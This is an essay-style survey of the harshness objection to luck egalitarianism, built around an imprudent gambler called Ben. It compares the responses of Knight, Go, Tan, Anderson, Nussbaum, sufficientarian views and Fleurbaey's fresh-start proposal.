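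Pluralists can answer that these objections apply to only one way of ranking the values. They could give great weight to urgent needs and little to a gain of a tenth of a unit. This is sensible, and roughly what Arneson does, but it once again allows that many small gains could outweigh Ben's need for a doctor. Some intermediate rule is probably best, and ordinary health services already use one when they refuse treatments that cost far too much for the good they do. But pluralists must still explain where the rule comes from, since neither luck egalitarianism nor a bare concern for need contains it.

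### Why charity may not be enough

In *Can Luck Egalitarianism Be Really Saved by Value Pluralism?*, Huzum argues that the pluralist's reply fails even if the pluralist finds a good rule and Ben gets his doctor. Knight quotes Huzum as saying that Anderson's complaint was that luck egalitarians' conception of distributive justice does not supply a moral justification for helping careless people, not that luck egalitarians were unable to find one.

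Whether this succeeds depends on how much luck egalitarians claim for their theory. A theory of promises does not explain why we should pull a stranger out of a pond, and that is not a flaw. If luck egalitarianism is only a theory of when inequality is unfair, it need not cover Ben's pneumonia either. But Dworkin began by asking what a state must do to treat its citizens with equal concern, and a theory meant to answer that question cannot leave saving Ben's life to some other value. Huzum's point is therefore strong against a theory with that aim, but weak against one that covers only unfair inequality.

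In *A Defense of Luck Egalitarianism* (2008) and a later book, Kok-Chor Tan limits distributive justice to how people fare relative to one another once their basic needs are met. Below that point, principles of humanity apply, and they can require rescuing someone even if that person was imprudent. Justice and humanity do not conflict on this view because they apply to different situations.

Knight replies that when a state gives its own citizen cheap treatment that will save his life, it seems wrong to call this merely humanitarian. Tan cites Rawls and Thomas Nagel as precedents, but both treat a citizen's claim on the state for basic needs as a matter of justice. Knight also argues that there is good reason to make Ana pay for Ben's treatment if refusing to pay would be unjust, but a much weaker case if it would only be inhumane. This argument seems less secure than the first, because governments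 also tax people for museums and parks, which hardly anyone thinks are owed in justice. Someone who accepts those taxes has little reason to object to a tax that keeps Ben alive.

It is harder for Tan to explain the manner of the help. A clerk at the clinic could tell Ben that he has no claim to be there and that his neighbours are being merciful, and according to the town's official philosophy this would be true. Ben gets the same antibiotics as the patient beside him, who does have a claim. The arrangement saves his life, but it makes him a supplicant. Anderson's test was whether a self-respecting person could endorse the policy while on the receiving end of it, and many people in Ben's position could not.

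Solidarity is a better candidate than charity, because members of a group who share one another's risks can help each other without looking down on anyone. In *Luck Egalitarianism and Political Solidarity*, Markovits (2008) places solidarity within luck egalitarianism. He blames the harsh results on theories that try to make each person's share track her choices exactly. More moderate theories only adjust shares in light of responsibility, and he argues that they contain a vision of solidarity among free and equal citizens. Yet Knight notes that Markovits justifies helping people who are needy through bad option luck by appeal to humanitarian considerations that can outweigh distributive justice. So even on this view, the reason to give Ben a doctor seems to come from outside the theory. Unlike need, solidarity may also give no reason to help a foreign tourist who gambles away his money in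 Ben's town.

These differences affect which readings of the harshness objection the pluralist reply can answer. Albertsen and Nielsen thought that the reply answers the complaint about terrible outcomes but not the charge of inconsistency with equal respect. It also satisfies people whose intuition is only that Ben should get a doctor, but not those who feel he is entitled to one.

A principle of basic needs does little to answer the complaint about disproportion. In another of their examples, Bullet Bill, a cousin of the Russian roulette player Bullet Bob, enters a contest with rubber bullets every fifth year. The worst he can reasonably expect is a bad headache, but he ends up with severe tinnitus and a rubber allergy that makes driving very uncomfortable. He has lost far more than he risked, but he probably still has everything he needs, so the principle gives him no claim to help.

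### Looking for the help inside the theory

By 2015 Knight had concluded that an outside guarantee was both unacceptable and unnecessary, which he said he had not recognised in his earlier work. He now argued that luck egalitarianism, properly understood, already protects the imprudent. One of his arguments relies on pooling option luck, as described in the previous section. Another concerns what makes a person answerable for past actions.

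Knight imagines surgeons dividing a woman's brain and putting each half, with her complete psychology, into a different body. The two survivors are different people, so they cannot both be her, and neither has the better claim, so neither is. If responsibility required strict identity, neither could benefit from the good choices she made before the operation, which seems unfair to both. Knight infers that responsibility depends on some psychological connection, which can be weaker or stronger. Bert, who nearly died in a motorcycle crash, may have become more cautious and readier to take advice, in which case the patient is only partly responsible for what the rider did. Society should then treat him, but it need not replace his motorcycle or make up his lost earnings, and it may ask him for a contribution. Since officials cannot tell which patients have changed, they should treat all of them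 as partly insured.

Johann Go's *Two-Level Luck Egalitarianism* objects to Knight's argument with a version of Bert whose head injury causes amnesia and a new personality. Bert would then escape responsibility because of damage his own recklessness caused, which is an odd result for a theory built on responsibility. The argument also has a timing problem, because the driver by the road needs an ambulance within minutes, before he has had a chance to reform. It fits Ben much better, since he has had twelve years to regret his bet.

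Knight's remaining argument is that nobody can be sure that people are ever truly responsible for anything, so a luck egalitarian government should treat people as partly blameless even in clear cases of fault. Everyone would then get a discount. But as Voigt pointed out about partial compensation, a discount on a life-saving operation may save nobody. Knight avoids the problem by paying for the surgery and leaving Bert to bear the lesser losses. That choice is obviously right, but a discount alone gives no reason to cover the surgery before the motorcycle. Knight has to assume that urgent needs count for more, which is the value he was trying to do without.

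### Go's two levels

Go keeps both values and tries to rank them. The first level of his theory covers basic needs and basic rights, such as liberty, education and equality before the law, which people receive whatever they have done. The second level covers all other benefits and burdens, including wealth, and a person's share of these can depend on her choices. Ben gets a doctor under the first level but does not get his 100,000 back under the second. Go insists that both levels belong to distributive justice, so he can answer Huzum's complaint more directly than Tan can.

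He offers luck egalitarian reasons for the first level as well as reasons of rights and respect. People cannot act responsibly without some education, freedom and security, so a theory that holds them responsible has to require that they have these. A starting-gate theorist will reply that Ben already had them at 18. Go answers with a distinction that Rawls drew in 1955 between justifying a practice and justifying an act within it. Legislators may consider responsibility when they write the rules for ambulances. If they adopt a rule of treating everyone, the crew apply it without reopening the question. This explains why the crew should not investigate fault, but not why the legislators should choose that rule over one that provides the basics once. A better answer might be that Ben at 30 still has fifty years of choices ahead of him, and he needs a home and his health to make them responsibly.

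Go also argues, much as Olsaretti did about stakes, that luck egalitarians must draw on other moral ideas to decide what consequences a choice should have. This allows a luck egalitarian to say that no penalty may affect the first level, but it does not show that she must. Go says at the outset that a plausible egalitarian theory has to uphold rights and respect alongside responsibility, and that he will not defend this claim at length. His conclusion about Ben depends mostly on that assumption, which Rakowski would not accept.

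The first level has exceptions. When there is not enough for everyone, fault can serve as a tie-breaker. Society may also refuse a rescue that would deprive many others of care, but it would refuse an innocent patient for the same reason. Go's exception for repeat offenders does single out the careless. If the uninsured driver crashes again and again, Go thinks the state should eventually stop providing expensive treatment, because the driver is using up resources that more prudent people need. He argues that the harshness objection is strong when someone has made a single mistake but much weaker when the negligence is habitual.

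Perhaps it loses some force, but Anderson's claim was that medical care is unconditional, and a man bleeding after his fifth crash needs it as much as he did after his first. The state could take away his licence after the second crash, which would protect the prudent better than withholding surgery would. Go's exception also weakens his argument that people need the first level in order to act responsibly. He acknowledges the tension and replies that rights and respect also support the first level, but those values would seem to forbid abandoning the driver.

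Go had complained that if rights cover enough goods, luck egalitarianism has nothing left to distribute. His own first level is broad, so the complaint could apply to him, but the second level still includes most of a rich country's wealth. The second level is also where his theory differs from Anderson's. Suppose two people both have secure homes, good schooling and a doctor, and one of them has inherited a million. A luck egalitarian sees an injustice, but on Knight's reading of democratic equality, Anderson has no objection to the inheritance as long as everyone keeps the guaranteed capabilities.

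## Do capability targets escape the objection?

Anderson's alternative to luck egalitarianism is also opportunity-based, since it guarantees capabilities. Premise 3 should therefore apply to it. If Ben has the capability to live in a home and does not use it, society has met its target and owes him nothing more. So either her view can also be harsh, or something other than its guarantee of options protects him.

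### What democratic equality guarantees

Anderson follows Sen in measuring people's freedom by their capabilities, but she does not want society to equalise all of them. She selects those that people need to escape oppressive relationships and to function as equal citizens in a democracy. Some people care about playing cards well or taking holidays in Tahiti, but nobody owes them free lessons or flights, since being bad at cards, for example, need not lower anyone's standing.

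The selected capabilities fall under three roles. As a human being, a person needs access to food, shelter, clothing and medical care, and also the conditions of agency, such as knowing her options and being able to weigh them. As a worker, she needs education, a free choice of occupation and fair value for her labour. As a citizen, she needs the vote and free speech, but also the use of roads, parks and the post, and the ability to appear in public without shame. At 30, Ben falls short in every role. He has no home or doctor, and few employers will hire a man who has nowhere to wash. Anderson calls homelessness "a condition of profound unfreedom", because a homeless person has only public places to live in.

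In each role, society guarantees lifelong access to a level of functioning, not the functioning itself. If a person joins a religious group that discourages voting, society has not failed her. The level is whatever a person needs to stand as an equal, which may be much less than others have. In the United States, it includes being able to read English but not obscure literary theory. It includes food that people would eat in company, rather than pet food or scraps from a dumpster, but not a gourmet's diet.

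Anderson needs a reason for guaranteeing these freedoms for life, since Rakowski could say that Ben had them all at 18. Her reason is that only just punishment for crimes and defence against violence can justify dominating or exploiting people. If Ben has to accept whatever terms a sweatshop owner offers him at 30, he is at the owner's mercy, and his fair share at 18 does not change this. Rakowski would deny that a bad bargain after a fair start counts as oppression, so the argument will not persuade him. But it explains why someone who cares about how people stand towards each other cannot stop caring once those people turn 18.

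Arneson's *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000) argues that Anderson's guarantee gives people too little above the threshold. It first appeared in 1999 as a comment on her article in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service. If a tax reform set the interests of people far above the threshold against those of people just above it, Arneson would favour the worse off, whereas he took Anderson to be indifferent. He also thought the guarantee too strict at the threshold, because society cannot keep some people there whatever it spends, and can keep others there only at too great a cost.

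Anderson (1999) replied in December that she is not indifferent to inequality above the threshold. She argued that the more easily rich people can turn money into political influence, the more reason a democracy has to tax them heavily. This qualifies Knight's reading that she has no objection to a large inheritance. But she saw no reason to mind that Bill Gates was far richer than her own comfortable family, provided he did not buy elections or oppress anyone. She conceded more on cost, allowing that a community of equals is an ideal rather than an absolute requirement. Society may make exceptions that it can justify to everyone, especially the people who do worst under them, though she thought rich countries should do so only at the margins.

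The guarantee is therefore weaker than it sounds. But her exceptions depend on what someone's needs cost, not on whether they are his fault, so they don't apply to Ben, whose doctor costs little.

### Insuring goods instead of causes

One objection to a lifelong guarantee is that people will stop being careful. Anderson agrees that an egalitarian state has to uphold personal responsibility, if only to avoid bankruptcy, and she describes two ways of doing so. Luck egalitarians insure people only against losses they are not responsible for, whereas Anderson would insure only certain goods, whatever caused the loss.

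A smoker with lung cancer therefore gets treatment, however freely she smoked. She gets nothing for the pleasures she misses in hospital, her dread of dying or her relatives' reproaches. Nor does Ben get his stake back. Anderson argues that people who know this still have plenty to lose and so have reason to be prudent. An official can ask Ben what he lacks without asking why he lacks it. The only exception is crime. A person who commits one can lose her liberty and her standing as an equal citizen, though even convicts keep their claim to food, shelter and medical care.

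This answers much of premise 3, because people have a claim to the guaranteed goods whether or not they are at fault. Anderson thought luck egalitarians could not offer the same guarantee, but Go's two-level theory suggests that they can, if they accept that claims to some goods do not depend on responsibility.

The incentive works best on people who have something to lose above the guaranteed set. At 18 Ben had 100,000 to protect. At 30, with a subsidised room and a food allowance, he could gamble the allowance every week if he knew society would replace it.

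### A duty that Ben cannot cancel

Anderson argues that Ben may refuse treatment, but that his signed card could not release others from the duty to offer it. Following Kant, she holds that a person's worth does not depend on anybody's desires, including her own, so others may not do certain things to her even with her consent. That is why a contract to become a slave is void, and she treats contracts that permanently give up basic capabilities in the same way. She bases this ban on the obligations of the people around Ben, because basing it on his interests would be paternalistic.

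Ben must also pay his share of the tax that funds ambulances for everyone else, because he owes them the same duty. The state can require this without judging whether he would be foolish to go uninsured. Christiano made a similar point in defending luck egalitarians against the charge of paternalism. Going without insurance can be prudent when the harm is unlikely and the money has better uses, so a government that claimed compulsory cover was always for people's own good would be deceiving itself.

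Sobel doubted that taking the viewpoint of the people who owe the duty removes all the paternalism. If they owe Ben a capability, cash will often provide it as well as food stamps or a wheelchair would, and will leave him freer, so insisting on the wheelchair looks like distrust. Anderson replied that society owes people particular freedoms, such as the freedom to move about, not the most freedom possible. Giving someone a wheelchair provides a capability, because the owner decides whether to go anywhere in it. She thought the choice between cash, vouchers and services should depend on the case, and that rental vouchers usually work better than public housing projects.

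Ben cannot easily gamble away a housing voucher, which is an advantage over cash. Choosing the voucher for that reason means predicting that he would gamble the cash, so some of the distrust remains. That seems a small drawback, since the people paying can fairly say that they owe him a home rather than money to bet with.

### When Ben turns down a job

Anderson lets society require people to work for access to functionings that depend on an income, but only if they are physically able to do the work, can find a job and can combine it with other duties such as caring for children. She defines effective access as being able to achieve a functioning with means already at one's disposal. A healthy man with a job offer therefore has effective access to food and housing even if he has no money.

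She defends the condition against Van Parijs's basic income. An unconditional income has to stay well below the lowest wage, or too few people will work to fund it. It might satisfy a surfer who is happy to camp on the beach, but it would be too little for struggling parents or for disabled people with special expenses. Society could pay much more if it required able-bodied people to do something useful. In return, it should try to ensure that full-time work pays enough to secure the basic capabilities. She also favours a qualified entitlement to a job for anyone willing and able to work. She objects to workfare schemes that make people do pointless tasks for their benefits without the dignity of a real job.

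Suppose the city finds Ben a warehouse job that would pay for a room and food, and he declines it because he would rather spend his days at the racetrack. Anderson replies that people in his position "will not be entitled to live off the dole forever". If he goes hungry, she cannot say that society has wronged him, and Rakowski would not say so either.

But the two would be agreeing about different situations. Ben cannot undo his bet, but he can take a warehouse job next week and eat. Anderson also does not make medical care depend on work, so a hospital must treat Ben if hunger or cold makes him ill. A convicted thief gets meals and a bed while Ben does not because a prisoner cannot go out and earn them. Ben can end his loss, and most people will probably find that much easier to accept than a death at the roadside.

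The difficulty comes when nobody is sure that Ben can end it. Perhaps he takes the job and loses it within three days because he cannot get up in the morning. Anderson accepts that officials must then make some limited judgements of capacity, as they do when they suspect a worker of faking a disability. Part of her own complaint against luck egalitarians then applies to her view, since an applicant again does better if he can show that he is helpless. Her officials would at least ask what Ben can do now, without having to decide whether he should have gambled at 18, which is less insulting but may require just as much prying.

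### Selling the wheelchair

Sobel raised a harder case, in which someone takes crazy risks, loses her legs and receives a wheelchair. After a few days she sells it on the black market and spends the money on alcohol. She now lacks the capability to get about, so the guarantee seems to entitle her to another wheelchair each time she sells one. Sobel guessed that if the state could not prevent such sales, it would eventually stop giving wheelchairs to people who kept selling them.

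Anderson answered that no just system has to tolerate abuse of its rules. Society may require the woman to show convincingly that she is ready to act in good faith before giving her another wheelchair. But it must offer her accessible means of rehabilitation, so that she always has a way to qualify again. On this view, if Ben sublets his subsidised room and bets the rent, the city may withhold a second room until he persuades it that he will live there.

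This concession is larger than it looks, because Anderson had promised access in her article to everyone "regardless of how imprudently they conduct their lives". Under the amended rule, Ben could fail to convince the city four times and spend the winter outdoors against his will, entitled only to a fifth attempt. The rule's harshness depends largely on how demanding the demonstration is, which she does not specify. Her position is still milder than Go's, because he would eventually let the state stop treating a driver who keeps crashing.

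All three critics also asked what happens when there is not enough help for everyone. Arneson imagined a park rescue team that can save only one of three groups: schoolchildren caught in an unexpected blizzard, expert climbers who knowingly chose a dangerous route, and drunken tourists who ignored the warning signs. The risks and the number of lives at stake are the same, and the park is about to close, so the choice will not affect how future visitors behave. He assumed that the climbers and the tourists have weaker claims than the children. Anderson agreed that the children come first, but because adults have special responsibilities to children. She also thought it reasonable to favour people who had kept the rules over people who had abused them. But if there were enough rescuers, she thought, leaving the tourists to die would be unjust. The team should save them and the park should fine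 them afterwards.

She did not extend this priority to organs. Sobel found it hard to believe that she would deny an innocent patient priority for a liver over someone who had knowingly ruined a healthy one by drinking. She replied that the liver should go to whichever patient will gain more years of life from it, even if that is the alcoholic. Otherwise gravely ill people would have to compete over who had lived more virtuously, with a smoker, for example, competing against a man who ate fatty food and never exercised. Her two answers are consistent if it is easier to establish that someone broke a posted rule than to judge a whole way of life. That may not hold for every patient, since a drinker who ignored repeated written warnings from his doctor is about as easy to identify as a tourist who walked past a sign.

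In Christiano's version, two people are deteriorating and the ambulance can carry only one at a time. One had bought insurance, and the other had spent the money on something else. Christiano thought it would be unjust to toss a coin between them, and more clearly unjust to take the uninsured patient first. Anderson replied that in a just society nobody would be uninsured, so the choice would not arise. In the United States of the time, she accepted some priority for insured patients in ordinary care, because hospitals needed the money from paying patients to treat anyone for free. In emergency care, she would set priority by triage alone.

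So Anderson gives responsibility some role in her theory, and by 1999 Arneson and Christiano did not think it should decide everything. She welcomed their softer positions but asked how badly off they would let a risk-taker become for the sake of desert or efficiency. She answered that, in general, nobody should become so badly off that she can no longer stand as an equal.

### Losses that no offer restores

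The philosopher Martha Nussbaum also developed the capability approach into a theory of basic justice, with a list of central capabilities and a threshold for them. In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she described the list as entitlements in ten areas without which no society can claim to be basically just. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she says the political goal is to get everyone in a nation above the same threshold, with more help for those who need more to reach it. She makes no exception for a person who was above the threshold at 18 and later fell below it, so on a natural reading the goal covers Ben for as long as he lives, whatever he did with his money. How much he would get depends on where his country sets the threshold. According to *Nussbaum's political liberalism*, she would let each nation set the level in line with its history and traditions, and she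 holds that every nation currently falls short.

Nussbaum sets the threshold in terms of combined capabilities, which consist of a person's internal capabilities and the social, political and economic conditions that let her use them. Internal capabilities are developed traits and abilities, such as skills, health and confidence. A government that teaches people to argue and then censors them has supplied only the internal part.

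Ben faces the opposite danger. Suppose he falls while sleeping rough and suffers a brain injury that leaves him unable to plan a week or remember to pay rent. If the city gives him a flat, it has supplied the external part, but he still lacks the capability to live there. Nussbaum holds that people with cognitive disabilities should have the same capabilities as everyone else, even if a surrogate has to exercise some of them, for instance by voting on their behalf. On that view the city owes Ben both a flat and someone to manage his rent, even though he turned down a room before the accident.

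If a worse injury left Ben permanently unconscious, the idea of access would no longer apply, because no offer could mean anything to him. Nussbaum excludes people in a permanent vegetative condition from equal political entitlements, and Anderson makes an exception for people so severely mentally disabled that they cannot function as agents. Ben would still need to be fed and kept warm, and these are functionings. Presumably neither philosopher would want the nurses to stop, but the reason for feeding him cannot be that it preserves his freedom to choose. Anderson recognises humanitarian obligations to everyone, such as relieving famine and disease. If she relies on those here, she does what Tan did for everyone below the level of basic needs, though for far fewer people. She would not be singling out the imprudent, because an innocent patient in the same condition would depend on the same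 obligations.

Addiction is less final. Anderson counts the psychological conditions of autonomy among the things society must secure. If Ben's gambling has become a compulsion he cannot control, an offer of a home does not give him effective access to one, and society owes him treatment as well. This answer depends on the treatment working. If it keeps failing, society can house him under supervision, which is closer to securing a functioning than a capability, or treat him as one of the exceptions.

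Society cannot repair permanent losses, so it also has a reason to act early. Capability theorists are divided on how early. Nussbaum thinks people can reasonably disagree about the right to use hard drugs, sell their organs or play very risky sports, and she observes that the usual compromises do not always make sense, since alcohol is legal though extremely destructive. Anderson's ban on giving up basic freedoms concerns contracts with other people, so it does not settle whether Bert may risk his own brain on a motorcycle. The goal of preserving capabilities does not settle this either, because riding without a helmet is one of Bert's freedoms and a head injury would take away most of the others.

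### When access is real and he still fails

People can also lose a capability. According to Nussbaum, they typically acquire an internal capability by functioning in some way and may lose it without the opportunity to function. Someone who has the opportunity but never takes it would probably lose the capability too. After twelve years without a job, Ben may no longer be able to keep regular hours. A society that wanted to preserve his capability to work would therefore have had a reason to get him working at 20.

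Nussbaum accepts this reasoning for children, whom the state may compel to attend school so that they become capable adults, but she rejects it for adults. Arneson has defended policies that push people into healthy ways of living, and Nussbaum says that she and Sen disagree with him because they value choice so highly. She makes one exception, for respect. Suppose the government gave every citizen a penny, which each could hand back in exchange for respectful treatment, and humiliated anyone who kept it. Nussbaum says the government may not offer that choice. Like Anderson's duty of aid, this restriction applies to how others treat people and leaves people free to live as they like.

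So if Ben, competent and well informed, refuses a decent room and a decent job for the rest of his life, both philosophers will let him go without them. He may die earlier than he would have under a government that aimed at functionings. Whether this is harsh depends on what "harsh" means. Nobody has abandoned him, because the offers remain open and a doctor will come if he wants one. But someone who objects to terrible outcomes however they come about will still object to this one.

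Nussbaum gives some reason to be suspicious of such cases. She says it would be odd to call a society good for giving people many capabilities if they never functioned at all, and she notes that in practice we usually infer a capability from functioning. One man who refuses a room may prefer the open air. But if the city offers rooms to 500 homeless people and only 20 accept, officials should inspect the rooms before concluding that the other 480 prefer the open air. The rooms may be dangerous or too far from work.

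### Renewal and the word "capability"

A guarantee can cover money or capabilities, and society can honour it once or throughout life. If we consider these two choices separately, we can see which one protects Ben.

| What society guarantees | If Ben has lost everything at 30 | If he also has a brain injury and cannot manage money |
|---|---|---|
| An equal sum, once at 18 | Nothing more | Nothing more |
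| Capabilities, once at 18 | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| An equal sum, again after every loss | Another 100,000 | Another 100,000, which he cannot use |
| Capabilities, for life | Medical care and access to housing | The same, with the help he needs to use them |

A capability view avoids abandoning people mainly by renewing their capabilities over time. Capabilities secured only once, at 18, leave Ben as badly off as money does, so premise 3 holds for a starting-gate capability view just as it does for Arneson's 1989 theory. The concept of a capability doesn't require renewal. Sen (1992), in *Responsibility and Fairness*, an extract from his book *Inequality Reexamined*, finds much plausibility in holding people responsible for what they control and not for what they could not have changed. A theorist could combine that thought with a capability measure and conclude that Ben's freedom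 at 18 was all that anyone owed him. Anderson avoids this conclusion because she holds that citizens owe each other the conditions of equal standing at all times, which in effect builds premise 4 into the guarantee.

Making capability the target still affects what Ben receives. Society has to renew only particular goods, so Ana does not have to refund his bets. The test of whether he has received those goods is also demanding, since a voucher or key he cannot use does not count. But society may stop once he can use what it offers, and under Anderson's rules it may also ask him to take a job or show good faith before he gets some of it.

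## What a sufficiency floor would change

Anderson's guarantee belongs to a theory of equal citizenship, but someone could reject that theory and still want the part that protects Ben. That part is a sufficiency floor, a level below which society may not leave anyone. A luck egalitarian or a supporter of low taxes could add one to their existing views. How much the floor would help Ben depends on how society designs it.

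### Having enough

Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its best-known defence in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of some resource to live, but only 40 units exist. If the units were divided equally, everyone would get four and all ten would die, whereas giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. Frankfurt thought that equality has no moral importance in itself. If everyone had enough, he wrote, it would be "of no moral consequence" whether some had more than others.

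In *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), Casal separated two claims in views like Frankfurt's. The positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to live above a certain threshold. The negative thesis is that certain further distributive requirements don't matter. In its strong form, it implies that inequality is irrelevant once everyone has enough. Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, reports her conclusion that principles of sufficiency can supplement but not replace principles of equality and priority. Some later sufficientarians keep the positive thesis but replace the negative one with a "shift thesis". As Timmer (2021) explains, this is the view that the reasons for benefiting people change once they have enough but do not disappear.

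Answering the harshness objection requires only the positive thesis. Suppose wellbeing is measured from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 25. Ben is at 10, and Clara was at 80 until a lightning strike left her at 40. A luck egalitarian who accepts the positive thesis can treat Ben because he has too little and compensate Clara because she had bad brute luck. Adding the negative thesis would not help Ben any further, and it would deny Clara compensation because she still has enough.

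Rakowski could agree that everyone should have enough and reply that Ben did at 18. A floor protects Ben only if his claim to enough lasts over time and holds even when he is at fault for falling short. The positive thesis, that having enough is important, implies neither condition.

Axelsen and Nielsen, in *Freedom from Duress*, defend the stronger view that distributive justice is fulfilled when everyone has enough. On that view Ben's treatment is a matter of justice, which is an improvement on calling it charity. But a luck egalitarian can make the same improvement by including a floor in the theory of justice, without becoming indifferent to Clara's loss.

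### Enough of what?

A floor can guarantee capabilities or functionings. The two differ when Ben refuses help, as he did with the room, and the difference matters most in an emergency. Suppose the temperature is minus 15 and Ben, who is sober, turns down a bed for the night. Under a floor of capabilities, the city must only keep the bed free and within his reach, so he may freeze, whereas under a floor of functionings someone must bring him indoors.

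Many cities would probably compromise by bringing in people who are drunk or confused and leaving the others alone. This sets a floor of functionings for people whose judgement is in doubt and a floor of capabilities for everyone else. It seems the best arrangement for emergencies, though it depends on outreach workers being able to tell the two groups apart at night.

Axelsen and Nielsen measure sufficiency in capabilities. In later work, they sort the central capabilities into three categories, connected with biological and physical needs, the fundamental interests of a human agent, and the interests of a social being, and argue that sufficiency requires a different pattern of distribution for each. Ben's case suggests why. The dose of antibiotics that cures his pneumonia does not depend on what his neighbours own. But he needs a phone to apply for jobs because employers assume that every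 applicant has one, though in 1970 he could have managed without. Part of a capability floor therefore rises as other people get richer, so a fixed sum of money cannot define it for long.

### How firm should the floor be?

Suppose Ben's town adopts a floor of capabilities and gives it absolute priority, spending nothing on anyone above the threshold while it could still help someone below. Karl Widerquist argues in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* that this rule would eventually leave nobody with anything to consume above the minimum. Rare diseases and accidents that are hard to prevent will always push some people below the threshold, so society would have to devote all its discretionary spending to harder and harder cases.

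In invented figures, the town's thousand taxpayers together have 10 million a year more than they need, and Ben's pneumonia costs 200 to treat. Three other residents have a rare disease, and spending 4 million a year on each would bring them slightly closer to the threshold but never up to it. Absolute priority would require the town to spend the whole 10 million. The three patients did nothing careless, and Ben is one of the cheapest people in town to help, so the expense is an objection to absolute priority, not to helping the imprudent.

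Knight thinks the standard doctrine gives people more than distributive justice allows in four respects: the size of the benefits, the number of people who receive them, the recipients' responsibility and desert, and the distribution above the threshold. He suggests that sufficientarians should balance sufficiency against other considerations.

The town could do this by counting each unit of benefit below the threshold as 20 units above it. A treatment that gives Ben 10 units then counts as 200. It comes before a festival that would give the other residents 150 units between them, but not before a road that would give them 300. This is a strong priority rather than a floor, since the town may leave some people below the threshold. In practice, a town that can build the road can also afford antibiotics, so Ben is at risk only if he needs something very expensive. An innocent patient with the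 same illness would then face the same risk, as long as the weight of 20 does not depend on fault.

### On what conditions, and how often?

If the weight does depend on fault, or if the town excludes people who caused their own losses, Ben again has no claim to help, as on Rakowski's view. A floor can still have conditions that he is able to meet now, such as Anderson's work requirement. Without conditions, he gets everything the floor provides even while he spends his days at the racetrack. Officials then don't have to judge whether he could have worked, but Ana, who does work, has to contribute more.

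Society also has to decide how many times to restore someone to the floor. Doing so only once, at 18, amounts to a starting-gate view. Allowing a fixed number of rescues postpones the problem. If the town promises three, an ambulance crew has to check Ben's record the fourth time he collapses and then leave him on the pavement, as in Anderson's roadside case.

The cost of restoring people to the floor every time depends mostly on what society restores. Giving Ben back his 100,000 after each of five losses would cost 500,000. Access to a room and a doctor might cost 8,000 a year, and the fifth lost fortune would add nothing to that, because the town never replaces fortunes. Repeated losses add to the cost only when Ben loses the guaranteed goods themselves, for instance by selling his food vouchers, and even then the town can provide meals instead.

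A limit on how many times people can get help makes more sense for things they normally need once, such as a rental deposit or a college course. If the town refuses to pay for Ben's fourth course, he still has a home and a doctor.

### Fresh starts for people who change their minds

None of these floors depends on what Ben now thinks of his bet. By contrast, Fleurbaey (2005), in *Freedom with forgiveness*, defended giving a fresh start to people who come to believe that they mismanaged their share of resources earlier. He argued that being able to change one's mind is an important freedom. Someone who spends everything at 20 on a way of life that she rejects at 40 has little of that freedom left.

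Arneson and Dworkin had already opposed help of this kind. Calo-Blanco (2021) summarises their reasons in *Fair income tax with endogenous productivities and a fresh start*. They objected that people would fake regret to get money, that it is unfair to reward the regretful for frugality they never practised, and that anyone worried about changing her mind could have insured against it.

Fleurbaey answered the complaint about fairness by supposing that helping the regretful cost nobody anything. Hardly anyone would then oppose it, so he thought that forgiveness raises no moral problem of its own and that, as with most redistribution, it should be judged by whether the gains to recipients outweigh the losses to those who pay. This seems too quick, because Ana could be happy for Ben to have money that costs nobody anything and still think it unfair to take the money from her. The argument does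 show that her complaint is about paying, so it is reasonable to ask how much she pays and how much good it does.

His answer about insurance is stronger. Nobody can observe regret, so everyone who bought the policy would claim on it. If a hundred people buy cover of 1,000 each and all claim, the insurer has to charge each of them a premium of 1,000, which makes the policy pointless.

### A saver and a spender

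Fleurbaey compared gains and losses using a measure he called the equivalent initial share. Calo-Blanco (2012), in *Responsibility, freedom, and forgiveness in health care*, defines it as the smallest amount of resources with which a person could have reached a situation as good as her current one, judged by her present preferences rather than those she had when she chose. Fleurbaey suggested that the best policy makes the smallest share in society as large as possible.

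Suppose a saver and a spender each have 100 units to last two halves of adult life. The saver uses 50 in each half. The spender uses 90 in the first half and has 10 left when she comes to share the saver's view that both halves matter equally. For illustration, suppose both women express that view by scoring a life as the product of the two amounts. The spender's life scores 90 × 10 = 900. She could have reached the same score with 60 units by using 30 in each half, so her equivalent initial share is 60, compared with the saver's 100.

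Now let the state take 12 units from the saver and give them to the spender for the second half of her life.

| | First half | Second half | Equivalent initial share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saver, no policy | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Regretful spender, no policy | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| Saver, after paying 12 | 44 | 44 | 88 |
| Regretful spender, after receiving 12 | 90 | 22 | 89 |

The spender gains 29 by this measure and the saver loses 12, because a small sum makes a large difference to someone with 10 units left. A larger transfer would push the saver further below the spender, so Fleurbaey's rule limits the transfer to about this size.

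The transfer is harder to arrange when there is also a contented spender, who also used 90 and 10 but would do it again. By his own preferences he has lost nothing and needs no fresh start, but an outside observer can't tell him from the regretful spender. Fleurbaey concluded that the best policy both transfers money and restricts what people can do early on, for example by making them save through social security taxes.

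If the law makes everyone keep at least 20 units for later, the regretful spender ends up with 80 and 20. Her score is then 1,600, the same as she would get from 40 and 40, so her share rises from 60 to 80 without any transfer. The saver loses nothing, since she was going to keep 50 anyway. The contented spender is worse off, because he has to set aside money for years he cares little about. Compulsory saving therefore helps people like Ana more than the transfer does, but it is harder on people who knew what they wanted.

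### Does Ben qualify?

In the chapter *Fresh starts* of his 2008 book, Fleurbaey distinguished between regret caused by learning something and regret caused by a genuine change in preferences. According to Calo-Blanco, the case for forgiveness concerns genuine changes in preferences, not mistaken beliefs or new information. Ben's most obvious regret is that he lost, and the result of a bet is new information. If he would place the same bet tomorrow with another 100,000, his preferences have not changed and he has no claim to forgiveness. He does have a claim if he now thinks gambling is a stupid way to live.

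Ben has pneumonia and no doctor, but he gets nothing from a fresh-start policy because he doesn't regret his choices. In *Fresh Starts for Poor Health Choices*, Albertsen (2015) makes this point against the economists Vansteenkiste, Devooght and Schokkaert, who had applied Fleurbaey's idea to health and criticised responsibility-based policies as harsh. Their proposal helps only people who regret their choices, so anyone who wants to protect all the sick has to add something to it, just as luck egalitarians have to add something to their own view.

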